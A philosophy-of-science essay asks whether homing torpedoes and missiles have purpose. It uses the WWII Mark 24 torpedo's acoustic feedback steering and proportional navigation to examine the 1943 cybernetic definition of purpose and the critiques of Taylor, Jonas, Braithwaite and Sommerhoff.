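# Whether a homing missile or torpedo has a purpose, and where in it the purpose would be

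## How a homing torpedo or missile steers itself

A homing torpedo is an underwater weapon that corrects its own course using signals from its target. A homing missile does the same in the air. In 1943 the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth, the mathematician Norbert Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow called such a torpedo "intrinsically purposeful". Ten years later the philosopher Hans Jonas denied that it had any purpose of its own. Does a homing device have a purpose, and if so, where in it or around it is that purpose?

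Much of that dispute depends on details of the mechanism. Every homing device has a receptor that registers a signal from the target, an effector that changes the direction of travel, and a coupling, which is whatever connects the two. The US Navy's Mark 24 torpedo of 1943 is a convenient example because it was simple and people who worked on it later described it.

The Mark 24 was designed to counter German submarines, which in late 1941 were sinking about 170,000 tons of Allied shipping a month. A submarine that detected an approaching aircraft could dive, making the aircraft's usual weapons useless. The Navy wanted a small torpedo that an aircraft could drop into the water and that would steer by sound. It called the weapon a mine to keep its nature secret. Harvard University and Bell Telephone Laboratories worked on it in parallel, and Gardner (1974), in *Mine Mark 24*, dates Bell's first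 successful run under both horizontal and vertical sound control to 22 July 1942. Accounts differ on when the weapon first sank a submarine. The Naval Submarine League's *Part Four*, from a history of American torpedoes, gives 14 May 1943, while Jolie (1978), in *A Brief History of U.S. Navy Torpedo Development*, gives July. Jolie counts 204 launches against submarines, with 37 sunk. American crews sank a submarine in 22 percent of their attacks with the Mark 24, against 9.5 percent for depth charges dropped from aircraft.

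### From the propeller's noise to the rudder

The torpedo was 84 inches long and 19 inches across, and an electric motor drove it at about 12 knots. Its receptor was four hydrophones (underwater microphones) around the middle of the hull, on the left, right, top and bottom.

Suppose that a submerged submarine lies ahead and to the left. Its propeller makes bubbles that collapse noisily, an effect known as cavitation. The sound reaches the left hydrophone directly. The right hydrophone lies in the acoustic shadow of the torpedo's own body and picks up less. Each hydrophone converts the sound into a small alternating voltage, and the Naval Submarine League describes what followed in the version that Bell Laboratories built:

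1. Amplifiers strengthen the two voltages, and rectifiers turn each into a steady voltage that rises with the loudness of the sound.
2. A circuit subtracts one from the other. The sign of the result depends on which side is louder, and its size on how much louder.
3. A further amplifier strengthens this difference and drives a relay, a switch that closes one way for a positive voltage and the other way for a negative one.
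4. The relay starts a motor, which swings the rudder to the left.
5. As the rudder swings, a potentiometer (a variable resistor) linked to it supplies an opposing voltage. When the two voltages cancel, the motor stops. The rudder now stands at an angle proportional to the difference between the left and right signals.

The rudder turns the torpedo to the left. As the nose swings toward the submarine, the sound reaches the hydrophones on both sides more evenly. The difference between their signals shrinks below the potentiometer's voltage, and the relay runs the rudder back toward the centre. Once the two signals match, the torpedo runs straight. If the submarine moves off to the right, the right-hand signal grows and the same process turns the torpedo right. The hydrophones and rudder therefore affect each other in a loop that lies partly outside the hull. The hydrophones act on the rudder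 through the wiring, and the rudder acts on the hydrophones through the torpedo's turn and the sound in the water.

Dickieson, whose group designed the electronics, recalls in *Early 'Smart Bombs' At Bell Labs* that the rudder turned "in the direction to equalize". He misremembers the explosive charge as several hundred pounds, when it was 92, but his account of the steering agrees with the Naval Submarine League's.

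The two signals also match when the sound comes from directly behind, but this balance is unstable. If the source is slightly to the left of dead astern, the torpedo turns left, which brings the source closer to the bow, and it keeps turning until its nose points at the source.

The top and bottom hydrophones controlled a second rudder, for depth, in the same way. This circuit also took input from a water-pressure gauge and a pendulum that measured the tilt of the hull. These kept the torpedo at a fixed depth while it circled, until a strong enough sound arrived. They took over again whenever the torpedo rose above a depth of about 40 feet, so that it would not hit ships on the surface.

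### The torpedo that receives nothing from its target

Most torpedoes of the period had no hydrophones. The American models ready for service in 1937 steered by gyroscope and kept their depth by pendulum and pressure gauge, according to *Torpedoes*, a chapter on the wartime work of the Navy's Bureau of Ordnance. A gyroscope is a fast-spinning wheel whose axis keeps pointing in the same direction. When a wave knocks the torpedo off course, the angle between the hull and that axis changes, and the steering gear moves the rudder until the hull lines up again. Jolie traces the device to a mechanism that the Austrian Ludwig Obry patented in 1894. At first it only held the torpedo to the line of the launching tube, so the crew had to aim by turning the ship. From about 1910, American torpedoes could turn onto a preset course after launch.

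The crew had to work out beforehand where the target would be. A torpedo at 30 knots covers about 1,000 yards in a minute, while a ship at 15 knots moves about 500 yards, so for a one-minute run the crew aimed 500 yards ahead of the ship. If the ship stopped just as the torpedo left the tube, the torpedo kept to its course and passed 500 yards in front of it.

So the older gyroscope torpedo and the homing torpedo both correct themselves, but to different standards. The gyroscope torpedo returns to a direction that the crew chose before launch, and nothing the ship does afterwards can alter that direction. The homing torpedo turns toward the current source of the sound, whether that is a propeller or a decoy. Many weapons combined the methods. The American wartime analysis *Countermeasures to the German Acoustic Torpedo* explains that the German acoustic torpedo of 1943 ran under gyroscope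 control until it came close enough to a noise source, then homed. The textbook *Naval Ordnance and Gunnery* mentions later types that could switch back and forth among a gyroscope course, a search pattern and homing.

### Error and negative feedback

Engineers define the error as the difference between a device's present state and its reference state. In a homing torpedo, the error is the angle between its heading and the direction of the target, and the reference state is an angle of zero. In negative feedback, the error causes an action that reduces it. A machine controlled this way is called a servomechanism.

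Negative feedback is much older than the torpedo. *The Engineering of Purpose*, a chapter on the history of feedback devices, illustrates it with the cistern of a flush toilet. When the water falls, a float falls with it and opens a valve, and the incoming water then lifts the float and closes the valve. James Watt's governor of 1788 regulated the speed of a steam engine in a similar way. Its spinning weights flew outward as the engine sped up, which reduced the flow of steam. In positive feedback, by contrast, the effect adds to its own cause, as when a microphone is too close to its loudspeaker and the sound builds to a howl.

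In *The Birth of Cybernetics*, the historian of science Pickering describes negative feedback as closing the gap between a current state and an "intended" one. The word "intended" suggests that somebody has an intention, but the control calculation requires only a state to compare with the current one. The term "reference state" describes this without implying an intention.

Take a target that is stationary and so far away that its direction hardly changes as the torpedo advances. The torpedo corrects its heading in steps, and each correction removes a fraction *k* of the error *e*. The next error is then

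*e* − *ke* = (1 − *k*)*e*,

and after *n* corrections the error is (1 − *k*)ⁿ times what it was at the start. One American design, the Mark 22, came close to this picture. It sent out pulses of sound, and each echo from the target changed the setting of a gyroscope, which held the new course until the next echo.

Let the target lie 20° to the left, and count errors to the right as negative.

| Fraction *k* | Next three errors | Behaviour |
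|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 30°, 45°, 67.5° | Turns away from the target |
| 0.5 | 10°, 5°, 2.5° | Closes in from one side |
| 1 | 0°, 0°, 0° | Points at the target after one correction |
| 1.5 | −10°, 5°, −2.5° | Overshoots, by less each time |
| 2 | −20°, 20°, −20° | Swings from side to side without end |
| 2.2 | −24°, 28.8°, −34.6° | Swings ever wider |

The error dies away only if each step multiplies it by a number between −1 and 1. That number is 1 − *k*, so *k* must lie between 0 and 2. At *k* = 0 the torpedo makes no correction. Below 0 it corrects in the wrong direction, which is positive feedback. A fitter could cause this by swapping the leads from the left and right hydrophones, even if every component works properly. Above 2 the torpedo corrects in the right direction but overshoots by more than the error it was correcting, so it never settles.

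The Mark 24 steered continuously, and delay can make a torpedo steered this way swing back and forth. Without delay, a rate of turn proportional to the error would make the error fade smoothly, however strong the correction. But a rudder takes time to move and a hull takes time to turn, so the torpedo is always responding to a slightly earlier error. Suppose it turns at *K* degrees per second for each degree of error, with a constant delay of *T* seconds. The swings die out only if *K* × *T* is less than π/2, or about 1.57. With a delay of half a second, *K* must stay below about 3.1. The Naval Submarine League says the stability of the Mark 24's steering "required study", and in 1942 such problems were at the limit of what engineers could do.

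Steering can also be much cruder than this. Gyroscope torpedoes had long turned the rudder only hard left or hard right, and the Harvard group found by analysis and trials that this would have worked equally well in the Mark 24. General Electric designed an even simpler system for the Mark 32, another torpedo that steered by echoes. While no echo came back, the rudder stayed hard to port and the torpedo ran in a circle. An echo switched the rudder hard to starboard, where it stayed until about a second after the last echo. The torpedo wove in along one end of the submarine's hull, though lags in the system shifted the point of impact toward the middle. The design worked in tests against submarines in 1944, even though no part of the horizontal steering measured how far to the side the target lay.

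### Moving targets and guided missiles

A device that keeps its nose pointed at the target travels in a straight line if the target stands still. If the target moves, the device's path curves toward the target's stern, and the device may be unable to turn sharply enough to follow that curve. British intelligence estimated that the German torpedo had a speed of 20 knots and a turning radius of about 100 yards. From figures like these, *Countermeasures to the German Acoustic Torpedo* concluded that most torpedoes approaching from ahead would miss the ship on the first pass and have to turn back for another. A ship faster than the torpedo would usually outrun it.

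Modern missiles mostly avoid the chase by a method called proportional navigation. (The name has nothing to do with the Mark 24's proportional rudder.) Picture the straight line from the missile to its target, the line of sight. Sailors know that if another vessel stays on the same compass bearing while it comes nearer, the two will collide. In the same way, a missile that is closing on its target will hit it if the line of sight keeps a constant direction. The missile's seeker therefore measures how fast that line is rotating, and the controls turn the flight path in the same direction at *N* times that rate:

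rate of turn = *N* × rate of rotation of the line of sight.

Designers usually choose *N* between 3 and 5. With *N* = 3 and a line of sight that rotates at 2° per second, the missile turns at 6° per second. As the missile turns, the line of sight rotates more slowly, and when it stops rotating, the missile flies straight toward the place where the target will be. In simple pursuit, *N* = 1, so the flight path turns exactly as fast as the line of sight and always points at the target. The missile is a servomechanism like the Mark 24, but the error it corrects is a rate of rotation, and its nose may point well ahead of the target for the whole flight.

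### Function, goal and purpose

In everyday speech, people use "function", "goal" and "purpose" almost interchangeably, and that confusion alone can make an argument about torpedoes fail. A function is what a thing is for, or what it contributes to something larger. The function of the relay in the Mark 24 is to switch the rudder motor, and that is still its function when its contacts have corroded and it can no longer switch the motor.

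A goal is the state toward which behaviour is directed, whether or not the behaviour reaches it or anyone wants it to. A hammer has a function but no goal, since nothing in a falling hammer corrects a badly aimed blow. The Mark 24 torpedo's behaviour has a goal in this sense, because the torpedo returns to its heading when a current pushes it off. Reaching the submarine remains the goal even if the battery runs out first.

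Most people use the word "purpose" to mean an end that somebody has in acting. The crew of the aircraft had the purpose of sinking the submarine before they released the torpedo, and would have had it even if the torpedo had been a dud. Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow held that any behaviour directed toward a goal is purposeful, whether a pilot or a torpedo produces it.

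## Purpose defined by behaviour

*Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow, 1943) arrived at this use of the word by sorting behaviour into narrower and narrower classes. The paper is seven pages long and mentions the torpedo once. It grew out of war work by Wiener and Bigelow. Pickering recounts that they had tried to build an anti-aircraft predictor, a device that would use an aircraft's tracked path to forecast where it would be when a shell reached it.

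### Sorting behaviour from the outside

The three men take an object, anything from an amoeba to a gun, and consider only its input and output. Input is any outside event that changes the object, and output is any change the object produces in its surroundings. They leave its internal organisation to a different kind of study, which they call functional analysis. For the Mark 24, this means considering the propeller noise and the torpedo's turns but ignoring the amplifiers and the relay. A torpedo with a helmsman inside would count as the same sort of object, as long as it turned in the same way at the same sounds.

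Rosenblueth and colleagues define behaviour as any change of an entity with respect to its surroundings. They admit that this covers almost everything that happens, so they narrow the definition by a series of divisions.

Behaviour is active if the object supplies the energy for it, even if someone stored that energy in it earlier. The Mark 24 ran on its own battery, so its run was active. A thrown stone behaves passively, because all its energy comes from the throw. A soaring bird also behaves passively, because it controls the energy of the rising air but doesn't supply it.

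Active behaviour is purposeful if it "may be interpreted as directed to the attainment of a goal", and purposeless otherwise. A goal is "a final condition" in which the object has reached "a definite correlation", in space or time, with another object or event. For the torpedo, that condition would be contact with the ship.

Purposeful behaviour involves feedback if signals from the goal modify it while it is going on. Rosenblueth and colleagues call only this kind "teleological". A snake's strike at a frog is not teleological in this sense, because it is over before a nerve impulse could travel from the eye to the brain and on to the muscles. Feedback behaviour is predictive if the object heads for where the target will be, and non-predictive if it follows the target's present position.

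| Example from the 1943 paper | Class |
|---|---|
| Thrown object, soaring bird | Passive |
| Clock, gun | Active, purposeless |
| Snake striking at a frog | Active, purposeful, without feedback |
| Amoeba following a source | Active, purposeful, with feedback, non-predictive |
| Cat chasing a mouse | Active, purposeful, with feedback, predictive |

Predictions can be of different orders. A cat chasing a mouse makes a first-order prediction, because it has to foresee only the mouse's path. Throwing a stone at a moving target takes a second-order prediction, of both the target's path and the stone's, and archery takes a higher order still. Receptors also limit what can be predicted. A bloodhound on a trail predicts nothing, because it can sense only how strong the scent is.

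The Mark 24 torpedo belongs with the amoeba because it turned toward the current source of the sound. A missile using proportional navigation belongs with the cat because it flies toward where the target will be. Nothing in the missile calculates that position, though; the controls only respond to the rotation of the line of sight. This makes no difference to someone who looks only at input and output.

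Rosenblueth and colleagues present their scheme as one possible way to classify behaviour. Each division picks out a feature that interests the classifier, they write, and behaviour could equally be sorted by whether the output is proportional to the input. They prefer their own divisions partly because they apply to both machines and organisms. They grant that the two differ deeply in structure, since organisms are largely proteins and other colloids and machines are largely metal, but they know of no qualitative difference that would call for separate methods of study.

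### Why the torpedo passes and the gun fails

Rosenblueth and colleagues call a torpedo with a target-seeking mechanism "intrinsically purposeful", but they deny that every machine has a purpose just because somebody built it for something. They give three counterexamples. A roulette wheel is deliberately designed to have no goal. A clock is designed for a purpose and runs in an orderly way, but it does not move toward any specific final condition. A gun can be used to hit a target, but hitting it is "not intrinsic to the performance of the gun", since anyone can fire a gun at random.

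"Intrinsic" in that phrase means only that reaching the goal is part of how the device performs, whoever launched it and for whatever reason. Once a gun has fired, the bullet flies the same way whether the target stays, moves or was never there, while a homing torpedo's course depends on the target throughout its run. Rózsahegyi (1969), in *A kibernetikai „belső cél" fogalom filozófiai tartalmáról*, a Hungarian article on the idea of an "inner goal" in cybernetics, likewise contrasts a gun, whose working the target does not influence, with a homing device, whose whole working changes when a target appears.

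Philosophers had long used "purpose" in a more demanding sense. In a tradition that *Organisms as Agents* (Nahas 2025) traces to Aristotle and Kant, a knife's purpose is extrinsic because its maker or user gives it that purpose, while an organism's is intrinsic because the organism grows, reproduces and keeps itself alive by its own activity. The Mark 24's purpose would then be extrinsic, like the knife's. So someone who denies that a torpedo is intrinsically purposeful may not be contradicting the 1943 paper.

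The paper's treatment of guns is hard to reconcile with one of its own examples, however. To illustrate purposeful behaviour without feedback, Rosenblueth and colleagues mention a machine that is set to strike a luminous object but is insensitive to light. The gyroscope torpedo of the 1930s was almost exactly such a machine, since the crew set its course to meet a ship it could not detect. But a gun on a fixed mount, carefully aimed at a lamp, fits the description just as well, and a page earlier they had classed guns as purposeless machines.

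"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" also states that all purposeful behaviour "may be considered to require negative feed-back", since some signals from the goal must direct the behaviour at some time. The snake meets this condition because it saw the frog before it struck. The blind machine doesn't, because only the person who aimed it received a signal from the lamp. Either the machine is purposeless, like the gun, or the purposeful object is the machine together with the person. The homing torpedo avoids this problem because its own hydrophones pick up the target's sound during the run, so it is a much better example of purpose than purposeful behaviour in general.

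### The machine that overshoots and the trembling hand

Rosenblueth and colleagues thought teleology had been discredited mainly because people took it to mean that a later event causes an earlier one. Limiting "teleological" to behaviour controlled by feedback also avoided this implication. A homing torpedo's rudder responds to sound that has already reached the hydrophones, not to the future collision with the ship. The torpedo's behaviour can therefore be both teleological and fully determined by earlier causes.

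Their main evidence that feedback matters in living things comes from a case where it fails. They imagine a machine that steers toward a moving light and overshoots by more each time, as the torpedo in the previous section does when *k* is 2.2, until it misses the light altogether.

They then describe a patient with damage to the cerebellum, a region at the back of the brain. At rest, the patient shows no obvious disturbance. When he is asked to carry a glass of water from a table to his mouth, his hand swings more widely as the glass gets closer, and the water spills. They found the likeness so vivid that they suggested the cerebellum controls the feedback in purposeful movement.

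This is a hypothesis about what goes on inside the patient, so it goes beyond the method they had set themselves. They guessed from similar output that the organisation was similar, which was reasonable as a guess about motor control. The similarity is much weaker as evidence that the machine and the patient both have purposes, because growing swings can occur in any loop that corrects too strongly or too late, such as an automatic valve or a person adjusting a shower whose hot water arrives with a delay.

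The two cases show that a "final condition" cannot be just whatever state the behaviour ends in. The patient's goal is to get the water to his mouth, although he spills it, and the machine's goal is the light, although it misses. The definition therefore needs some other way to identify the goal.

### Taylor's objections

Seven years later Richard Taylor, a philosopher at Brown University, criticized the definition. The October 1950 issue of *Philosophy of Science* included his criticism, a reply by Rosenblueth and Wiener, and a rejoinder by Taylor.

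The 1943 account of purpose defines behaviour as any change of an entity with respect to its surroundings. Taylor (1950), in *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness*, points out that a still object then behaves whenever the things around it move. A rock on a beach, for example, behaves as the tide goes out. This does follow from the wording, but it does little harm to the account. The rock supplies no energy, so its behaviour is passive and cannot count as purposeful.

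The word "correlation" is a more serious problem, because the whole definition of a goal depends on it. Taylor observes that "Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" uses the word only once and never defines it. He therefore takes it in the ordinary sense, in which two things are correlated if they are related to each other in some way. But everything is related in time and space to everything else. A bullet fired at random comes to rest in a definite tree, and a clock that runs down at eleven does so at a definite interval before the noon train. If that is enough for a final condition, the gun and the clock are purposeful after all.

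Taylor also considers a stricter sense, a constant relation between kinds of things, such as that between the two hands of a clock. He thinks this sense would leave the 1943 argument unchanged. It would not exclude clocks, because a good clock keeps a constant relation to the sun.

He also did not think one could easily pick out the goal of an inanimate process without tacitly bringing in human purposes. During a run, a torpedo drains its battery, disturbs the water, approaches a noise and perhaps explodes against a hull. People who know what torpedoes are for immediately single out the explosion as the goal. Someone who had never heard of naval war could learn from watching a torpedo turn that it heads for noise, but would have to learn from another source that the noise matters only because it leads to a hull.

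Taylor's restatement of negative feedback leaves out the goal. He suggests that an object is under negative feedback when the effects of its behaviour act back on it to oppose whatever it is doing. This definition also leaves out any reference state, which makes it too broad for an engineer. A falling stone fits it, because the stone's motion produces air resistance that opposes the motion and grows with speed, but nobody would call the stone a servomechanism. The Mark 24 differs from the stone because its correction depends on a comparison between the loudness on its left and on its right. That comparison is easy to find in the wiring but harder to find by observing only the torpedo's external behaviour.

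### A car that follows a man

In their reply to Taylor, Rosenblueth and Wiener complained that he seemed to object to nearly everything in the paper. Their best-known argument uses the example of a car that follows a man along a road "with the clear purpose of running him down". In the passage that *The Engineering of Purpose* reproduces, they ask what important difference it makes to the analysis of the car's behaviour whether a human drives it or mechanical sense organs and controls guide it.

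It may make no difference for the few seconds of the chase. The man runs left and the car turns left. To get out of the way, he needs to know where the car is heading and how tightly it can turn, and in both cases he can predict its path by assuming it will steer toward him.

Over a longer stretch the two cars would probably behave differently. A driver might recognise the man as his brother and brake, or decide to wait for him at the next corner. The automatic car would do neither unless an engineer had provided for it. Rosenblueth and Wiener could accept this without giving up their position, because these are still differences in behaviour, and a more elaborate machine could remove them. The problem with their example is that they describe the car as having a clear purpose before they ask whether the driver matters. When there is a driver, the purpose is clear because readers already know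 what it is for a person to want to run somebody down. Taylor was disputing whether the automatic car has a purpose in the same sense, and the fact that both cars follow the same path cannot settle that.

The reply also changed the theory in two ways. According to Rózsahegyi, Rosenblueth and Wiener insisted that a designer's aims have no bearing on whether a servomechanism is purposeful, and named the goals of several devices. A torpedo that steers by sound has the source of the sound as its goal, and a device that steers by light has the light. These goals are objects, whereas in the 1943 version of the theory a goal was a condition.

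Rózsahegyi takes an explanation of the shift from the philosopher Israel Scheffler. Signals from the goal are supposed to guide the behaviour, but a final condition cannot send signals because it does not exist until the behaviour is over. Only an object that exists throughout, such as a ship with its propeller turning, can send them. She does not think the goal can be just the object, though, because Rosenblueth and Wiener allowed that one device might seek light and another avoid it. Both devices receive signals from the same lamp, so the difference between them lies in where each ends up relative to the lamp, which is again a final condition. The two descriptions are compatible if the lamp supplies the signals and the goal is a relation to the lamp. Neither the 1943 paper nor the 1950 reply consistently distinguishes the source of the signals from the goal.

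In 1943 only active behaviour could be purposeful. Rosenblueth and Wiener now also conceded that passive behaviour could be purposeful, such as that of a compass needle, which the earth's magnetic field turns toward the north. There was a good reason to drop the restriction. A bomb without an engine that glides toward a light and steers with its fins gets its forward motion from gravity, much as the soaring bird gets its lift from the air. It would be odd to call a torpedo purposeful and such a bomb purposeless merely because the torpedo has a motor. But the rule about energy had also excluded the rock on the beach and everything that simply falls or drifts. Without it, only the words "directed to the attainment of a goal" are left to exclude those cases.

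### Belief and desire

Taylor conceded in his rejoinder that the reply had removed some of the difficulties. He also accepted the complaint that he had criticised one idea of purpose without offering his own. He then proposed that behaviour is purposeful if the agent desires some future state of affairs, believes that behaving in a certain way will help to bring it about, and behaves in that way.

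The driver of the car fits this account because he wants to hit the man, believes that turning the wheel to the left will bring him closer, and turns it. He has a purpose even if the man jumps clear, because he still has the desire and the belief. The automatic car receives a signal from the left and its wheels turn left, but Taylor sees no desire or belief in that.

Neither the desire nor the belief has to be conscious. Taylor says that a man whose chair collapses under him had believed it would hold him, even if he had never thought about the chair. Taylor has to allow this because people do most things without rehearsing their reasons. But if the man's belief consists only in his readiness to sit down, an opponent could say that the torpedo "believes" the ship is on its left because it is ready to turn left. To exclude the torpedo, Taylor would have to explain what a tacit belief involves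 beyond a readiness to act. He could answer that the man's belief connects with other things he knows and wants, so that he would test the chair if he saw a crack in its leg and warn a heavy guest about it. The Mark 24 torpedo had nothing comparable to connect with its turn.

He also argues that an observer has to infer other people's purposes from what they do, but nobody has to watch himself walk to the kitchen to know that he is going for a glass of water. If purpose were only a pattern in outward behaviour, it would be hard to see how the agent could know it before the pattern had appeared.

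The disagreement was older than cybernetics. Taylor pointed out that the philosopher Ralph Barton Perry had already reviewed a virtually identical thesis in 1917, with the thermostat and the steam engine's governor as examples. In *Purpose as Tendency and Adaptation*, Perry provisionally defined an action as purposeful if it is determined by its agreement with what the agent expects, a definition that resembles Taylor's. The torpedo was a more impressive example than the governor because it chases something rather than holding a speed steady.

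### Death as the goal of life

In his 1953 critique, Jonas objected to the phrase "final condition". Every living thing dies, so if the goal of a process is its final condition, death is the goal of life. By the same reasoning, the goal of a clock is to run down. Both conclusions are absurd. Death ends an animal's striving, and nearly everything the animal did before then helped to delay its death.

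This objection is decisive against the definition as worded. "Final" can mean last in time or what something is for, and the definition relies on the second meaning but states only the first. A homing torpedo that finds no target stops when its battery runs out, but nobody thinks running out the battery was its goal.

Rosenblueth and colleagues could answer that they had required a definite correlation with another object or event, and that a stopped clock has none. But as the noon train showed, that requirement is too easy to meet. Feedback gives them a better answer. In their stricter, teleological class, the difference between the object's present state and its final state has to control the behaviour. A homing torpedo corrects harder when it is turned farther from its target, but a clock's distance from being run down does not control anything in this way. A fully wound clock runs for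 longer, at the same rate.

The clock fails this test, and so does the animal if death is taken as its goal, because a healthy animal that escapes a predator does not then change its behaviour to bring about its death. But this answer abandons the phrase that Jonas attacked, since it identifies the goal by the correction, whether or not the goal comes last in time. It also leaves unanswered his wider complaint that such a goal is still nobody's end.

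### What "may be interpreted" allows

The definition is also vague. Behaviour is purposeful if it "may be interpreted" as directed to a goal, and Rosenblueth and colleagues acknowledge that readers might find this too vague to be of use. A page later they call their definition "relatively vague, and hence operationally largely meaningless". They keep the concept anyway because of voluntary action.

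Someone who decides to drink chooses to bring the glass to his mouth, and the movements follow without his choosing which muscles to contract or by how much. When an experimenter electrically stimulates the motor area of the brain, muscles move but the subject has not chosen anything. Rosenblueth and colleagues think this is why such experiments had explained so little about voluntary movement. They conclude that the purpose of a voluntary act is a physiological fact, not an arbitrary interpretation.

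That may well be true of the drinker, but it proves nothing about the torpedo, because the argument starts from a person's awareness of acting voluntarily, and nobody in the dispute thinks the torpedo is aware. The argument also fits badly with a method that considers only input and output. If purpose is something that happens inside the drinker, his behaviour is only evidence of it, and a torpedo that behaves similarly might have no purpose. The drinker's awareness is irrelevant, however, if purpose is only a pattern of behaviour. The 1943 paper relies on that awareness to show that the concept of purpose is worth keeping, then uses behaviour alone to extend the concept to machines.

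The phrase "may be interpreted" excludes nothing if it means only that somebody could describe the behaviour as directed at a goal, since a poet can describe a river as longing for the sea. A stricter reading, that the behaviour makes no sense unless one assumes a goal, excludes the torpedo, because the engineers at Bell could explain each turn of the rudder by voltages and a relay.

A third reading relies on experiment rather than interpretation. The experimenter disturbs the object or its surroundings and watches whether its behaviour changes to compensate. If the lamp is moved after the gun has fired, the bullet keeps to its path. If the hands of a clock are held back for five minutes, the clock stays five minutes slow. If a roulette wheel is nudged, the ball drops into a different pocket and shows no tendency to return to the first. But if a Mark 24 is knocked off its heading, or the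 submarine moves to its other side, the torpedo turns until its nose points at the noise again. It will do this from nearly any angle, within the limits of its battery, its speed and the range of its hydrophones.

On this reading, the definition no longer depends on what anyone is inclined to see in the behaviour. Whether a torpedo would turn back is a fact about the torpedo, whether or not anyone tests it. A single run may not reveal it. A well-aimed gyroscope torpedo and a homing torpedo can follow the same straight track to a ship at anchor, and an observer can tell them apart only if the ship moves or something else disturbs the run. The observer still doesn't need access to the wiring, so the 1943 method still works, but the torpedo's internal organisation, which the method leaves out, explains the result.

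The experiment establishes that the torpedo's behaviour is directed toward a goal. It does not establish that the torpedo has the desire and belief Taylor asked for, or the end of its own that Jonas found missing. It also does not distinguish homing devices from a compass needle, which swings back to the north when pushed aside and follows a strong magnet carried around it.

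## Steering toward a thing and being pulled toward it

Many other things behave like the compass needle. A ball released anywhere in a bowl ends up at the bottom. A pendulum pushed aside by a gust swings back and eventually hangs straight down. An iron nail slides toward a nearby magnet and changes direction if the magnet moves. The sun's gravity pulls constantly on a planet. Hardly anyone thinks these things have goals, and if a definition of goal-directed behaviour includes them, meeting it does little to distinguish the torpedo.

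The planet is easy to exclude because, unlike the torpedo, which returned to its heading after a disturbance, it doesn't return to its old path. If a passing body speeds up a planet on a circular orbit by 1 percent, the planet will from then on swing about 4 percent farther from the sun on the far side of its orbit. The pendulum, the ball and the nail are harder to exclude because all three return after a disturbance.

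### Message and force

Jonas denied that the torpedo had a purpose, but he distinguished it from the nail. The magnet supplies the force that moves the nail, while the influence from the torpedo's target, he argued, acts as a message and does not supply the force. A battery powered the Mark 24. The noise that reached it was far too weak to move it, and what little push sound exerts on a body is away from the source.

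Jonas imagines a magnetic torpedo. Suppose that a ship's steel hull attracts the torpedo strongly enough to drag it through the water. The torpedo then reaches the ship as a nail reaches a magnet, and it needs neither a motor nor a rudder. Now suppose that the same magnetism only deflects a small needle inside the torpedo, which closes a switch and starts a motor that turns the rudder. The torpedo again reaches the ship because of the hull's magnetism, perhaps by the same path. But the second torpedo, unlike a nail, has wiring that an engineer could change. Swapping two leads could make it turn away from ships, and hydrophones could replace the needle without changes to the rest.

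This distinction works better than the 1943 rule that the object must supply its own energy. It groups the bomb that glides toward a light with the torpedo, because the light only controls the bomb's fins. The compass needle belongs with the nail, because the earth's field itself turns the needle.

One awkward intermediate case would be a third torpedo, with a battery-driven propeller and an iron rudder pulled directly by the magnetism of the target's hull. The target would supply the force that steers the torpedo but not the force that propels it. The steering force is presumably the one that matters, because it makes the correction. If so, this torpedo is no more guided by a message than a weathervane is, even though it has a motor.

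"Message" is also a loose term, since the ship sends nothing on purpose and nobody inside the torpedo reads anything. It only has to mean that one influence controls the release of energy from another source. A skier who sets off an avalanche also delivers a message in this sense, because the energy comes from the snow's height on the slope. But nothing corrects the avalanche's path if it veers away from the skier. The torpedo's target controls energy that comes from elsewhere, and goes on controlling it in a way that reduces the error.

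### Braithwaite on plasticity

Several writers of the 1950s and 1960s tried to define goal-directedness without words like "message". *A Cybernetic Analysis of Goal-Directedness* (1976) names Richard Braithwaite, Gerd Sommerhoff and Ernest Nagel among those who tried to replace "goal-direction" and "purpose" with non-teleological terms.

Braithwaite, a Cambridge philosopher, gave his account in *Scientific Explanation* (1953). A system's initial state and the conditions it meets on the way determine a chain of events. Braithwaite calls the class of all sets of conditions that lead to the goal the system's "variancy" with respect to that goal. The behaviour is plastic if the variancy has more than one member, meaning that the system can reach the same goal under different conditions.

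A homing torpedo can still hit if the ship turns, slows down or stops, so its variancy with respect to the hit, the range of conditions under which it hits, is much larger than a gyroscope torpedo's. Someone who had watched many runs could learn roughly what that range is without opening the torpedo. If he expected the conditions of the next run to fall within it, he could predict a hit without knowing which way the ship would turn. Braithwaite thinks a teleological explanation amounts to this kind of prediction, which refers to a later event without requiring that event to cause the earlier ones.

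The ball in the bowl is plastic too, because it reaches the bottom from any point on the side. But plasticity can also include having different ways to reach a goal. In a passage that appears in the Nature Institute's *Goal-Directed Activity in Life*, the biologist E. S. Russell lists as a rule of such activity that an organism may reach the same goal "in different ways, and from different beginnings". He adds that when an organism normally combines several methods, more of one can make up for a shortage of another. The Mark 24 could start from many positions, but its only method was to turn toward the louder side. If its rudder jammed, it had no other means of steering left or right.

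William James had drawn a similar contrast in *The Principles of Psychology* (1890). When a card lies between iron filings and a magnet, the filings press against the card, whereas Romeo, with a wall between him and Juliet, finds a way around or over it. The Mark 24 torpedo was closer to the filings than to Romeo in how many ways it could reach its target, because a ridge of rock between it and a submarine would have stopped it much as the card stops the filings.

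### Sommerhoff on matching the target's turn

Sommerhoff's *Analytical Biology* (1950) requires a particular causal structure, which he calls directive correlation. An earlier event affects two later, simultaneous events, and the goal depends on how those two combine. Sommerhoff calls the earlier event the coenetic variable, from a Greek word for "common", because it is the common cause of the other two.

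Take a submarine that lies straight ahead of a homing torpedo and then turns left, holds its course or turns right. Its choice is the coenetic variable. It determines where the submarine will be a little later, and through the sound it also determines how the rudder moves and where the torpedo goes. In a simplified picture, with the submarine able to move far enough to matter, the result depends on the pair:

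| | Torpedo steers left | Torpedo runs straight | Torpedo steers right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Submarine turns left | Hit | Miss | Miss |
| Submarine holds course | Miss | Hit | Miss |
| Submarine turns right | Miss | Miss | Hit |

The rudder's response is directively correlated with the submarine's movement, with respect to the hit, if each movement the submarine could make produces a matching response and only matching pairs of movement and response lead to a hit. The homing torpedo meets both conditions. The gyroscope torpedo would hold the same course whatever the submarine did, so the correlation is absent even when it hits.

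Sommerhoff's definition concerns what would have happened as well as what did, so meeting it is a matter of degree. The correlation may hold when the target turns gently and fail when it turns more tightly than the torpedo can follow. An engineer could measure the range of turns over which the correlation holds, and the result would not depend on what anybody wanted the torpedo to do.

The table describes a real achievement only because the outcomes in the six squares marked "Miss" are possible. A torpedo with a broken relay could produce any of them. If the laws of nature had ruled them out, the hydrophones and wiring would have had nothing to contribute.

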